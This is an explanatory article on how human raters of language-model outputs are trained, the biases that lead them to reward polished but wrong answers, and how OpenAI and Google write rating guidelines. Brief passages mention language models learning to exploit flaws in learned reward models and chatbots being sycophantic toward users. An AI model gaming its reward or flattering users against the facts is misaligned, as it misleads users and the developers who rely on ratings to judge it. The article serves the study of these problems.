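# Training and Qualifying Human Raters Who Judge Language-Model Outputs

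## What raters judge and how their judgements are used

AI developers, or companies working for them, pay human raters to judge the output of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A rater reads a prompt (the text a user typed) and one or more responses from a model, then records which response is better, how good it is, or where it goes wrong. Developers use these records to train the model to give the kinds of responses raters favour, and to test it after training. Raters are also called annotators, labelers or AI trainers.

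Developers need raters because a language model first learns only to predict text, which is different from doing what a user wants. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls this an "objective mismatch" and gives humour as an example. It is very hard to write down criteria for how funny a response is, so a developer cannot train on them directly. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nathan Lambert gives the intuition for why raters are still useful, which is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. This is often true, but it is least true when the bad answer is well written.

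### One prompt, rated five ways

Suppose a user writes: "I cycled 30 km to a town at 15 km/h and came back by the same road at 30 km/h. What was my average speed?"

Response A reads: "Great question! You rode out at 15 km/h and back at 30 km/h. Since both legs cover the same distance, they count equally, so your average speed is (15 + 30) ÷ 2 = **22.5 km/h**. That's a very respectable pace for a round trip!" Response B reads: "20 km/h. 60 km took 3 hours."

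Response B is right. The ride out took two hours and the ride back took one, so the slower speed counts double. Response A's error is in a single clause, "they count equally", which sounds like a reason. A is also much more polished, meaning it has more of the fluency, confidence, length and formatting that don't affect whether a response is correct.

Two raters now judge the pair, one who does the division and one who goes by the writing. The ranking task adds a response C, "Roughly 20 km/h, I think."

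| Form of rating | Rater who does the division | Rater who goes by the writing |
|---|---|---|
| Preference comparison (which is better?) | B | A |
| Score from 1 to 7 | A gets 2, B gets 6 | A gets 6, B gets 4 |
| Ranking, best first | B, C, A | A, B, C |
| Error marking | Marks "they count equally" in A | Marks nothing |
| List of criteria, including "gives 20 km/h" | A fails it, B passes | A fails it, B passes |

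Preference comparisons are the most common source of training data, but they discard much of the information in a rater's judgement. Many interfaces ask how strongly the rater prefers one response. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale without a tie that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, used in its early work. Anthropic then reduced each answer to A or B for training. A rater who chose B because they knew A's arithmetic was wrong would therefore leave the same record as one who chose B only because it was shorter. The preferred response also only has to be better than the other one. If B had given 21 km/h, a careful rater could still have chosen it for being closer to the correct answer.

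A score rates a response without comparing it to another, but it combines correctness, tone and everything else into one number. Some projects also ask raters to explain their scores. In *I Work in Hollywood*, a screenwriter's account of taking up this work, the first task was to read a user's conversation with a chatbot, judge it against a "bible" of how the assistant should respond, score it from 1 to 5 and justify the score. A written justification at least lets a reviewer see whether the rater checked details such as arithmetic.

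Ranking several responses yields more data per reading than choosing between two. A ranking of *k* responses contains *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs, so three responses give three comparisons and four give six. But one mistake can also produce several wrong comparisons, as when a rater ranks an incorrect response above two correct ones.

Error marking is the most demanding task for a rater. Random guessing gets half of preference comparisons right on average, but a rater has to find a faulty clause to mark it. Lambert lists fine-grained marks and written feedback among the less explored forms, which provide a richer signal but are more complicated to collect.

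The two raters agree only in the last row of the table, because a list of criteria, which the industry calls a rubric, can contain the answer, and the rater then only has to look for it. Whether the judgement is correct then depends on whoever wrote the list. If that person had worked out the sum as A does, both raters would follow the list and fail the correct response. Writing such lists has become paid work. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) describes contractors who write them both to teach models and to evaluate their responses, and likens the job to designing the bar exam.

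### From ratings to a trained model

Developers usually use ratings to train a language model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They typically begin by training the model to imitate examples of good responses. The model then writes two or more responses to each of many prompts, and raters compare them. The developer uses these comparisons to train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which response raters would prefer. The reward model gives each response a score, and a formula converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater would prefer one response to the other. Finally, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

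In that last stage, the reward model judges the responses in place of the raters, and it has learned only from their choices. If raters keep choosing responses like A, the record does not show whether they liked the explanation, the friendly tone or the bold type, and the reward model may learn to reward any of these. Chaudhari and colleagues warn that a reward model built from limited feedback assigns inaccurate values to inputs unlike those it has seen. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on this stage of training, adds that a learned reward model is an approximation with flaws that the language model can learn to exploit.

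Developers tend to collect comparisons in rounds. Lambert reports that comparisons help most when the responses come from the model in training or a closely related one, so a developer who has improved the model needs new comparisons of its new output. Meta collected data for Llama 2 in 14 stages. Raters therefore keep encountering the latest model's mistakes rather than those they learned to spot in the previous one. A bad choice can also affect the rest of a long conversation. When raters judge every turn, the conversation traditionally continues from the response they chose, so if a rater picks A, the later turns follow from its answer of 22.5 km/h.

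Developers also use the same forms of rating to evaluate finished models. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) presents a training method that uses no human preference data, but its evaluation still includes human judgement. On creative writing, people preferred the trained model to the one it started from 70.5% of the time. Chaudhari and colleagues note that the people who evaluate a model may differ from those whose ratings shaped the reward model. This difference can help a developer worried about polish, because evaluators who judge substance separately from polish can expose a habit that the original raters rewarded. Evaluators who share the original raters' taste for polish will report that the model has improved.

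### Who does the judging in late 2026

Some developers employ raters themselves. Others find them through online crowd platforms or buy the work from data vendors, which recruit and manage the raters for them. Josh Dzieza's feature *You Could Be Next*, which beSpacific excerpts, attributes ChatGPT's fluency to thousands of people whom the vendors Scale AI and Surge AI hired to write example answers and grade the chatbot's own. The Chinese version, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), reports that the industry was disappointed because this kind of grading had produced chatbots that were very good at sounding clever but too unreliable to be of much use. Programming was the exception, because a computer can check whether code runs, and a model can learn from that by trial and error.

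Developers have since taken a large part of the judging away from raters. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists the three sources of reward now in use: human feedback, automatic checks (mostly in mathematics and programming), and rubrics applied by another language model. The cycling question needs no rater, because a program that compares the final answer with 20 will fail response A every time, using almost no compute. *What Broke & Why* recommends making tasks checkable wherever possible and keeping learned reward models for open-ended helpfulness, which programs mostly cannot check. For example, if the cyclist asks for a plan to get fit for a 60 km ride, a program has no correct number to compare the response with.

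Rubrics scored by an automated judge are also used for these open-ended tasks, sometimes with very little human involvement. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses several leading models to score each response against each criterion, then trains a smaller model to reproduce the median score. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) combines rubric scores, an overall score and checks by code. It uses human raters only at the end, when three ordinary users without expert training provide a small sanity check alongside several automated judges. Its code can verify length, keywords, formatting and counts, so "automatically checkable" does not always mean that a program checks whether the response is true.

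AI developers still use human raters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September, states that the company engages workers through data work platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the next card in November, found no meaningful differences in the section on training. Job listings also show demand for people. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* counted 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate on 4 December 2026, though that figure includes work other than rating. Nobody outside the developers can say how much of the feedback still comes from people, and Lambert calls the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models unknown.

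The kind of work people do has also changed. One worker in Dzieza's feature, under the pseudonym Katya, joined a project in which several hundred people wrote prompts, then ideal responses, then detailed lists of what made those responses ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results. Her next offer was closer to the older sort of rating. It involved judging real users' conversations with a chatbot on criteria that included how well it followed instructions and whether its tone was suitable. According to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), the people doing such work include laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

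This division of work probably makes a rater's job harder. Programs grade responses to questions that have an answer key, so raters get more of the questions that don't, where an error may be in the middle of a long, well-written response.

### Consistent, in agreement, or correct

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test of whether an automated judge is good enough to replace a rater. A researcher has at least three people and the model judge the same 50 to 100 examples, then checks whether the model's judgements match the group's as well as a randomly chosen person's do, with some allowance for the model being cheaper. At least one of six models passed on nine of ten datasets. Those models were of GPT-4o's generation, well behind today's.

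The basic test compares the model's judgements with other people's, which is reasonable if those people are right. If they share a mistake, a model that makes the same mistake will pass. (The paper also offers a version that compares the model with a single expert.) The same problem arises with human raters, and "a good rater" can mean three different things.

A rater is consistent if they would judge the same pair of responses the same way today and next week. A rater agrees with the developer if their judgement matches the one the developer's own staff would give when following the written instructions. A rater is correct if the response they mark as accurate is accurate.

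Raters can be consistent and agree with one another but still be wrong. Someone who always picks the longer response is perfectly consistent, and picks A every time. Suppose ten raters judge the cycling pair. Nine go by the writing and choose A, while the tenth does the division and correctly chooses B. Of the 45 possible pairs of raters, 36 agree on A, so the agreement rate is 80% even though only one rater in ten is correct. A majority vote also returns A, and a manager looking for unreliable workers would suspect the one correct rater first. If the developer's reference answer came from somebody who also skimmed, the nine would match that too.

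Checking raters for consistency and agreement is still useful because it can reveal errors. A rater who gives opposite verdicts on the same factual question must be wrong once, and when two raters disagree about a fact, at least one of them is wrong. Their agreement, however, is only weak evidence that they are right. On some other questions, there is no standard beyond agreement. For example, the developer decides how warmly a chatbot should reply to someone who asks whether they are lovable, as users did in the conversations the screenwriter graded, and a rater who applies that decision faithfully has done the job. Most responses involve both kinds of question. The developer may choose the tone of the fitness plan, but its weekly mileage may injure the cyclist whatever the developer prefers.

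Agreement is also by far the easiest of the three to measure. It only requires comparing two raters' judgements, whereas measuring correctness requires someone who has worked out the answer. A developer or vendor that selects and trains raters by what is easy to count will tend to get raters who agree, but who may or may not catch the mistake in response A. The question for each stage of testing and training is therefore which of the three it improves.

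## Which errors raters miss, and what sways them

Researchers can measure how often an ordinary rater would choose response A, the well-written wrong answer to the cycling question. They plant errors in responses, or find existing ones themselves, and then record how raters judge those responses. Most of these studies hire crowd workers, who do short paid tasks on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific. The workers typically get brief instructions and no practice, so the results describe raters before any real training.

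### What an overall score leaves out

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of raters to score each response from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group answered yes or no to ten questions about errors, such as whether the response went off topic, repeated itself, refused a reasonable request or stated something false. The responses were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers, from four language models and a set of reference texts. Raters made 4,440 judgements of 900 responses, including quality checks.

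The researchers then fitted a regression, a formula that predicts the overall score from the errors the other group marked. It gives each type of error a weight, which is how far the score falls when that error is present. Refusing to answer lowered the score most. Factual errors lowered it much less, and so did inconsistency, meaning that the response misreports something in the prompt. (Four types got no weight at all, but they were also the rarest, so the data say little about them.)

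A single overall score can therefore hide a factual error almost completely. The regression can't show whether the scorers missed these errors or noticed them and didn't much mind. It also depends on the other group having marked the errors correctly, and those raters agreed least about factual errors. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, their agreement was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors. Raters can recognize a refusal by reading the response, but they can't recognize a false date that way unless they already know the right one.

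### Confident wording

Hosking and colleagues next tested whether tone affects which errors raters catch. They gave the models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively and persuasively, or cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic. Other instructions asked for simple or complex language. As before, one group of raters gave overall scores and another marked errors. A third group rated how assertive and complex each response was. Raters made 7,200 judgements of 1,500 responses. Because the instructions might also have changed how many mistakes the models made, the researchers labelled 300 responses themselves to estimate the true error rates.

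| Hidden instruction about tone | Responses in which crowd raters marked a factual error | Responses in which the authors found one |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authoritative responses had the most errors, but the crowd marked the fewest in them. Even if every mark was right, the crowd caught at most about one in eleven errors in authoritative responses, one in five when the models had no instruction about tone, and just over half in cautious responses. But the crowd also marked more errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, although the authors found fewer, so some of those marks were probably false alarms. Inconsistency with the prompt followed a similar pattern. The crowd marked factual errors about equally often in responses with simple and complex language.

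The authors' percentages are rough. Their 300 labels cover five versions of the instructions, or about 60 responses each, and fewer after they removed refusals. They also concede that their labels are not strictly unbiased. Part of the gap may also come from how the study combined raters' marks. The first experiment used the most common verdict on each response. If this one did too, a rater who caught an error could have been outvoted, like the one who did the division in the cycling example. Still, these problems seem unlikely to explain a difference as large as 2% versus 25%.

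Assertive responses also got better overall scores. Quality correlated with assertiveness at 0.68 and with complexity at 0.53, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Some of this is probably deserved, since a model that sounds unsure often gives a less useful answer, and the cautious instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues say they can't tell whether assertiveness makes a response seem better or whether good responses seem more assertive. The error marks are stronger evidence of a bias, because how firmly a model states something doesn't affect whether it is true.

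### Length and grammar against facts

The researchers in the tone experiment had to estimate how many errors the responses contained, whereas Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, planted the errors themselves. They had GPT-4 write twelve kinds of answer to 40 general questions and corrected the results by hand. Some answers were right, some had minor factual errors such as invented names or wrong numbers, and some had major ones. One answer with major errors recommended dealing with stress by drinking ten cups of coffee a day and practising "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. Other answers were factually correct but had the spelling or grammar mistakes of someone learning English. Each kind came in versions of about 100 and 50 words.

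Wu and Aji made 5,280 comparisons from these answers, and 377 crowd workers judged them. Another 20 people, whom the paper calls experts, judged a sample of 200. They all had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, but the researchers did not select them for knowledge of the topics. GPT-4 and Claude-1, an early Anthropic model, judged the answers too.

Wu and Aji turned the judgements into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. Every kind of answer starts at 1,000 points and gains or loses points as it wins or loses comparisons. A kind that is *d* points ahead of another has an expected score of 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) against it, counting a tie as half a win. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%.

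| Kind of answer | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| One minor factual error, 100 words | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 | 1265 |
| Several minor factual errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Correct but ungrammatical, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |
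| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |

By the formula, crowd workers would favour a correct answer over an equally long one with several major errors only 59% of the time, compared with 83% for experts. The crowd's ratings also put long answers with major errors ahead of short correct ones, with an expected score of 58%.

One explanation is that many crowd workers weren't reading. The interface made them wait 20 seconds before answering, but they may not have spent that time reading, and their agreement with the experts was barely above chance. Their choices weren't random, though, because in the full results they rated all six kinds of long answer above all six kinds of short answer, whatever errors the answers contained. A longer answer about stress may well be more useful, so some preference for length is reasonable, but it is harder to defend when the longer answer contains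 an error such as the ten cups of coffee.

Asking crowd raters directly about accuracy didn't help them much in spotting errors. When Wu and Aji had raters judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, the crowd rated short correct answers only slightly higher on accuracy than short answers with several major errors (963 versus 955).

The experts did better, but length still swayed them. They rated a correct answer 133 points lower when it was cut to half its length, almost as large a drop as when several minor errors were added (138 points). The models were biased too. GPT-4 separated right from wrong far more sharply than the crowd did, but it rated correct answers in bad English below fluent ones with major factual errors. Both models are several generations old, so these results are weak evidence about today's automated judges.

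Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) came across the same problem in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, while testing whether training small open models on ChatGPT's responses was a cheap way to catch up with it. It seemed to work at first. When 71 crowd workers compared the imitations with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, they rated about 70% of the imitation responses as equal or better.

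Tests with known answers gave a very different result. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the larger imitation model's score fell from 20% before this training to 15% after it, while ChatGPT scored 31%. The models had learned ChatGPT's style. The share of responses that GPT-4 judged authoritative in tone rose from 57% to 98%. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the imitation model did too 81% of the time, up from 13%.

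Gudibande and colleagues conclude that raters who lack expertise or have little time can miss errors in confident, well-structured responses. This is plausible, but the comparison is indirect, because the workers didn't judge the Natural Questions answers. On some of the 255 prompts, the imitation model's response may really have been as good. The study shows most clearly that a developer who relied only on crowd preferences would have thought the models had nearly caught up.

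### When both responses are equally polished

Raters do better when the wrong response is not more polished than the right one. For *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) had a model write two factual responses, mostly five sentences long, to each of 100 prompts. They then changed one to three facts in one of the responses, such as a name, number or date, and tried to keep the style the same. Three human raters without special expertise compared every pair.

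The raters chose a tie in 18% of cases. When they did pick a response, their choice matched the known answer 76.83% of the time on average. Over all the pairs, they picked the sound response about 63% of the time and the flawed one about 19%. That is clearly better than guessing, but about one comparison in five would still teach a reward model to prefer the version with false facts, even though that version had no advantage in style. GPT-4o, an older model, matched the known answer between 63% and 78% of the time without tools, depending largely on its instructions.

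Unlike errors of fact, errors of reasoning can often be found without looking anything up, as in the cycling question. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave participants step-by-step solutions to grade-school maths problems from a dataset with planted mistakes, including wrong operations, missing steps and bad unit conversions. Participants who read the solutions as ordinary text caught 73.5% of the errors, taking about 65 seconds per problem. They missed the rest even though the maths was easy, they knew they were looking for mistakes, and nine in ten of the solutions in the pool had one.

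Raters catch some kinds of error much more often than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 crowd workers a model's reasoning about whether the behaviour in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable. Each worker saw one case and said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. Workers flagged 69% of the cases with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but only 39% of those that left out a necessary step. They also flagged 15.5% of the cases in which the reasoning was sound.

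A wrong sentence is much easier to notice than a missing one, and some workers may also have thought the missing step was too obvious to need stating. Overlooking omissions is a concern for developers because they were also the most common fault when Park and colleagues examined untampered model reasoning. Omissions accounted for roughly 56 to 68% of the chains, depending on the model.

Park and colleagues also varied the tone by swapping words such as "might" for words such as "definitely". Workers flagged an error in 50% of hedged chains and 40% of confident ones. These averages appear to include chains without errors, so a confident tone may have prevented some false alarms as well as causing workers to miss real errors. Moral judgements about pictures are also quite different from ordinary rating work. But the direction is the same as in Hosking and colleagues' experiment, and because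 only a few words differed here, the result can't be explained by confident responses being longer or containing more claims.

Raters do worst when the subject is too hard for them. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with 125 high-school graduates and questions from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct verdict. Those who saw only the solution were right 53.8% of the time. Those who also saw the model's full reasoning were right 60.4% of the time, and those who saw an explanation written afterwards to defend the answer were right 58.3% of the time.

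The paper concludes that reasoning and explanations make people accept answers whether or not they are correct, but its published figures suggest that they mostly make people accept more correct answers. With the full reasoning, participants accepted 76% of the correct answers, up from 61%, while their detection rate for wrong answers went from about 47% to 45%. With the defence, the detection rate fell to about 42%. Each group judged only 100 wrong answers, so drops this small could be chance. The extra text still didn't help participants find wrong answers, which is a poor result for developers because they hire raters to find them.

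None of these studies used responses from the strongest models of late 2026. Those models make fewer mistakes on the kinds of questions tested, and the mistakes that remain are probably harder to spot. Researchers also include many errors in the responses they show participants, which gives participants a reason to be suspicious. A rater who has just read thirty sound responses has much less reason to check the next one.

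### Readers who know the subject

Readers can treat citations as a sign of quality without opening them. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from members of the public who asked their own questions and compared answers from two models with web search. Voters preferred longer answers and answers with more citations. In about 800 conversations, the researchers used a model to check whether each cited page supported the claim beside it. Citations that supported the claim made an answer more popular (a coefficient of 0.29, where zero would mean no relationship), but irrelevant citations had almost the same effect (0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect, although a reader who opened them would have had good reason to vote against the answer.

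Researchers who judge answers to scientific questions seem less swayed by length. *SciArena* (2025) used a similar voting system and found a length coefficient of 0.141, compared with 0.33 in Search Arena and 0.25 in Chatbot Arena, which compares chatbots in general conversation. Its voters also favoured citations that supported the claims they were attached to.

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons, made by 102 researchers. After controlling for which models wrote the responses and how much unique content each contained, they found that voters had no significant preference for length and slightly preferred responses with fewer citations drawn from a wider range of sources. In a smaller set of 169 comparisons, PhD-level judges were less likely to prefer responses whose in-text citations didn't match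 the reference list, which suggests that some of these judges were looking closely.

So not all readers prefer long, heavily cited answers. It isn't clear how much of the difference comes from expertise, since scientific questions also differ from what people ask a general chatbot. These analyses also didn't test whether the answers the researchers preferred were correct, and someone who is unimpressed by length can still miss a false claim.

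### Why polish has the advantage

The simplest explanation is that checking for errors takes more work than noticing polish. A reader sees response A's friendly opening and bold type at a glance, but checks the sum only after suspecting an error.

Paying per task makes this worse, because a rater who checks every claim earns less per hour than one who trusts the writing. Hosking and colleagues told the raters who marked errors to check facts with Wikipedia or Google. These raters earned £0.60 per pair of responses and a median of more than £13 an hour, so a typical rater spent less than three minutes on each pair. That time included reading the prompt, which could contain a whole news article, reading both responses and answering every question about each one. Looking up a single claim could easily take a third of it. The raters who gave only an overall score earned half as much per pair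 and spent under 90 seconds on it.

First impressions may influence judgements that ought to be separate. As a check on attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters a response that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters scored it below the other response more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention. They correctly marked these responses as irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, although answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false. The researchers suspect that raters decide early that a response is bad and then expect to find other faults. Some raters may instead have taken "factually incorrect" to mean "wrong for this question", despite instructions to ignore the request when judging facts. If first impressions are the cause, a response that starts well would also get less scrutiny.

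A rater can read every word of a response, pass an ordinary attention check and still judge the response's accuracy by its tone.

Nobody had shown these untrained raters examples of well-written wrong answers or told them which errors they had missed, so their weak results don't show that training fails. Hosking and colleagues suggest that trained and properly rewarded raters could reduce the problem. They also found a small sign that raters' habits can change. When raters had just gone through the list of possible errors, their overall scores followed those errors more closely than the scores of people who had never seen the list. However, Wu and Aji's crowd workers were asked separately about accuracy and still barely distinguished right from wrong. Prompting raters to think about errors may change how much weight they give to the errors they find, but they still have to find them. For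 the cycling question, raters might need to learn to do the sum every time, while the high-school graduates judging university-entrance physics would have needed to know more physics.

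## Deciding what to reward and writing the instructions

A rater who checks the arithmetic in every response still has to decide how much an error matters when the explanation is clear and friendly. Developers don't want each rater to settle this alone, so they write guidelines that define the criteria, rank them, and give a rule for when they conflict. They also include worked examples, especially of borderline cases. Then they test the draft on a few raters and revise it.

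### OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is an early and unusually open example. It describes how OpenAI used the judgements of about 40 contractors to train InstructGPT, the forerunner to ChatGPT, and includes an excerpt from the instructions for the model's final evaluation.

The contractors judged whether responses were helpful, truthful and harmless. A helpful response follows the user's intention and helps them with their task. A truthful one contains accurate information and doesn't mislead. A harmless one doesn't hurt people physically, psychologically or socially, or damage property, the environment or important institutions.

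Definitions this broad give raters little guidance, so OpenAI added examples. A helpful response answers the question the user meant to ask, even if they phrased it badly, and doesn't ramble. A truthful summary adds no details that are missing from the original text. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, a truthful response rejects the premise instead of saying the reason isn't totally clear.

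When the criteria conflicted, raters usually had to favour the more truthful and harmless response. The other could win only if it was much more helpful, was only slightly less truthful or harmless, and didn't concern a high-stakes subject such as medicine, law or lending. A detailed packing list that gets the age of a tent company wrong could therefore beat a vague but accurate one. If two responses were about equally helpful but flawed in different ways, raters had to give the lower rank to the one more likely to harm the user, or record a tie if they couldn't tell.

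For borderline cases, OpenAI suggested that raters ask themselves which response they would rather get from a customer assistant. This works well once a rater has found the errors, but a rater who hasn't would probably prefer response A, the friendly wrong answer to the cycling question.

The rule also leaves raters to decide what counts as "much more helpful" or "slightly less truthful". All 19 contractors who answered a survey agreed that the instructions made their task clear, but two contractors comparing the same responses agreed only about 73% of the time.

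The excerpt gives six examples of helpful behaviour, three of truthful behaviour and four of harmless behaviour. Two of the helpfulness examples concern clear wording and length. A rater can settle all three truthfulness examples by reading the source text or from general knowledge. The excerpt includes no instruction to look up a claim or redo a calculation. The form that raters filled in for each response had a similar balance. They gave an overall score from 1 to 7 and answered eleven yes-or-no questions, only one of which was directly about invented information. Most of the others concerned following instructions, offensive content or expressing opinions.

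During the project, Ouyang and colleagues revised instructions that proved confusing or inconsistent. They first asked raters whether a response was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because raters had to speculate about how somebody might use the text. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the response contained violent content or denigrated a protected group.

Some problems remained, such as conflicting scales in OpenAI's instructions for a separate task on toxic language. OpenAI asked raters to score how plausibly a response continued a sentence on a scale from 0 to 2, but then described what scores of 1, 4 and 7 meant. In one example, 2 counted as plausible, though it would be close to the bottom of a seven-point scale.

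A pilot can catch this kind of mistake. A few people who didn't write the guidelines judge the same pairs of responses, and the writers look at where the judgments differ. But raters may all miss the same error, so the writers also need to include some pairs for which they have already worked out the right judgment.

### Helpfulness first in training, truthfulness first in evaluation

OpenAI had the contractors put helpfulness first when they labelled the model's training data, and applied its rule in favour of truthful and harmless responses only in the final evaluation.

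Suppose a user writes, "Write a short post telling my cycling club that magnetic knee straps cure joint pain." Response D is a lively post that makes this claim. Response E explains that there is no good evidence for a cure and offers a post asking whether anyone in the club has tried the straps. A careful rater looks up the evidence and finds that D's main claim is unsupported.

The rater chooses D if helpfulness comes first, because it is what the user asked for, but chooses E if truthfulness and harmlessness come first. The exception for much more helpful responses doesn't apply to D, because the unsupported claim is the point of the post and the subject is medical. The rater gives opposite answers despite knowing the same facts and taking the same care both times.

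The training data would record only that D won, not that the rater knew its claim was unsupported. Anyone who later combined the training and evaluation data without knowing about the change might also conclude that the careful rater was inconsistent.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged the mismatch. They wrote that they had evaluators prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness "since this is what we really care about", but that doing the same in training required difficult design decisions, which they left for later. The model would have to learn to refuse some requests, and might then refuse innocent ones too. Applications also carry different risks, so one rule about refusals might not suit all of them.

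This is a real difficulty, but the model still became more truthful despite the choice. On tasks where it was supposed to use only the information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, the model it started from. This is probably because false answers are usually unhelpful too. A wrong answer of 22.5 km/h doesn't help someone who wants their average speed, so both orderings favour B over A. The orderings lead to different choices only when a user wants something untrue or harmful, or when a response is useful despite its errors. Ouyang and colleagues didn't train a second model with the priorities reversed, so their results can't show how much the ordering reduced truthfulness.

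### Google's manual for search raters

Google was already writing guidelines for people who judge search results long before chatbots became popular. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* that the current edition, from September 2025, has 182 pages and that Google counted about 16,000 raters in 2023. Most of the manual is about web pages, but Haynes (2025) found that this edition added three examples of AI Overviews, the model-written summaries in Google's search results. One illustrates a low rating and two illustrate the lowest.

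In Google's *General Guidelines* (2025), raters score the quality of a page separately from how well a result meets the searcher's needs. In one example, someone searches for the number of octaves on a guitar, and the result shows the number for a piano, with a link to a good page about pianos. The page gets a medium to high quality score, but the result gets the lowest score for meeting the searcher's needs. A single overall score might have fallen in the middle, which would hide that the page was good but about the wrong instrument.

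Accuracy also limits the score a result can get. A result with inaccurate information can't earn the second-highest rating for meeting needs, however good it is otherwise, and a wrong answer to a simple factual question gets the lowest rating, so raters don't have to weigh good writing against a false answer. Under OpenAI's rule, a much more helpful response could still win despite a small error.

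The manual also gives more practical guidance on finding errors. In one example, somebody searches for Air Canada's phone number, and Google directs the rater to compare the result with the number on the airline's contact page. They don't match, so the result gets the lowest score. Another example is a fake report of the singer Miley Cyrus's death, with a warning that a site can look like a traditional news site without being accurate. For every page-quality task, raters must research the website's reputation using outside sources, and Google gives them sample searches that exclude the site's own pages.

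Under Google's manual, raters judge most pages by the effort, originality and skill that went into them, and pages meant to inform by their accuracy as well. On subjects such as health and money, they consider whether the page agrees with established expert opinion and what experts think of the site. This is a sensible shortcut for a rater who isn't a doctor, but it works less well for chatbots. Raters can research the reputation of a hospital's website, but they can't use reputation to choose between two responses from the same model, so they have to check the claims in each response.

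Google revises the manual often. In a post about the manual's first full public edition, Google (2015) explained that "the guidelines reflect what Google thinks search users want" and that it changes them as its understanding improves. Google (2023) described a later revision that simplified the definitions of one rating scale and removed outdated and redundant examples. Rijo reported that in March 2024 Google made significant factual inaccuracies a marker of untrustworthy pages.

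Each edition of Google's search quality rater guidelines includes a log of changes, which helps anyone comparing old ratings with new ones. Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples* (2025) quotes a spokesperson saying that the September edition "makes no change to our rating guidance". If so, a change in scores after that edition shouldn't be due to new rules.

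Slashdot's *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart* reproduces part of a 2025 Guardian investigation, in which a worker rating Google's AI products complained that guidelines changed too quickly to enforce consistently. Developers need to revise guidelines as their models start making new kinds of mistakes. But if raters haven't absorbed the last revision, the data will contain judgements made under different standards, and the developer will have no way to tell which standard each rater used.

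### What reported guidelines emphasize

AI developers rarely publish their current guidelines, so most of what outsiders know comes from leaks and from workers. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes documents from a project in which OpenAI uses hundreds of contractors to review real ChatGPT conversations. A contractor reads the user's prompt, summarizes what the user seems to want, then rates and criticizes several responses. Writing the summary first helps because it makes the contractor think about the request before seeing how well each response is written.

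One of the guides describes an excellent response as one that understands the user's intent, gives helpful and accurate assistance, and has a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". This description has more words about style than about accuracy. That is weak evidence about the whole guide, but the other aims Cox reports also concern how the chatbot treats users. OpenAI wants it to be less sycophantic, meaning less likely to flatter people or agree with them regardless of the facts, and to stop presenting itself as human-like. Reducing sycophancy can also improve accuracy, since a sycophantic chatbot may accept a user's false claim.

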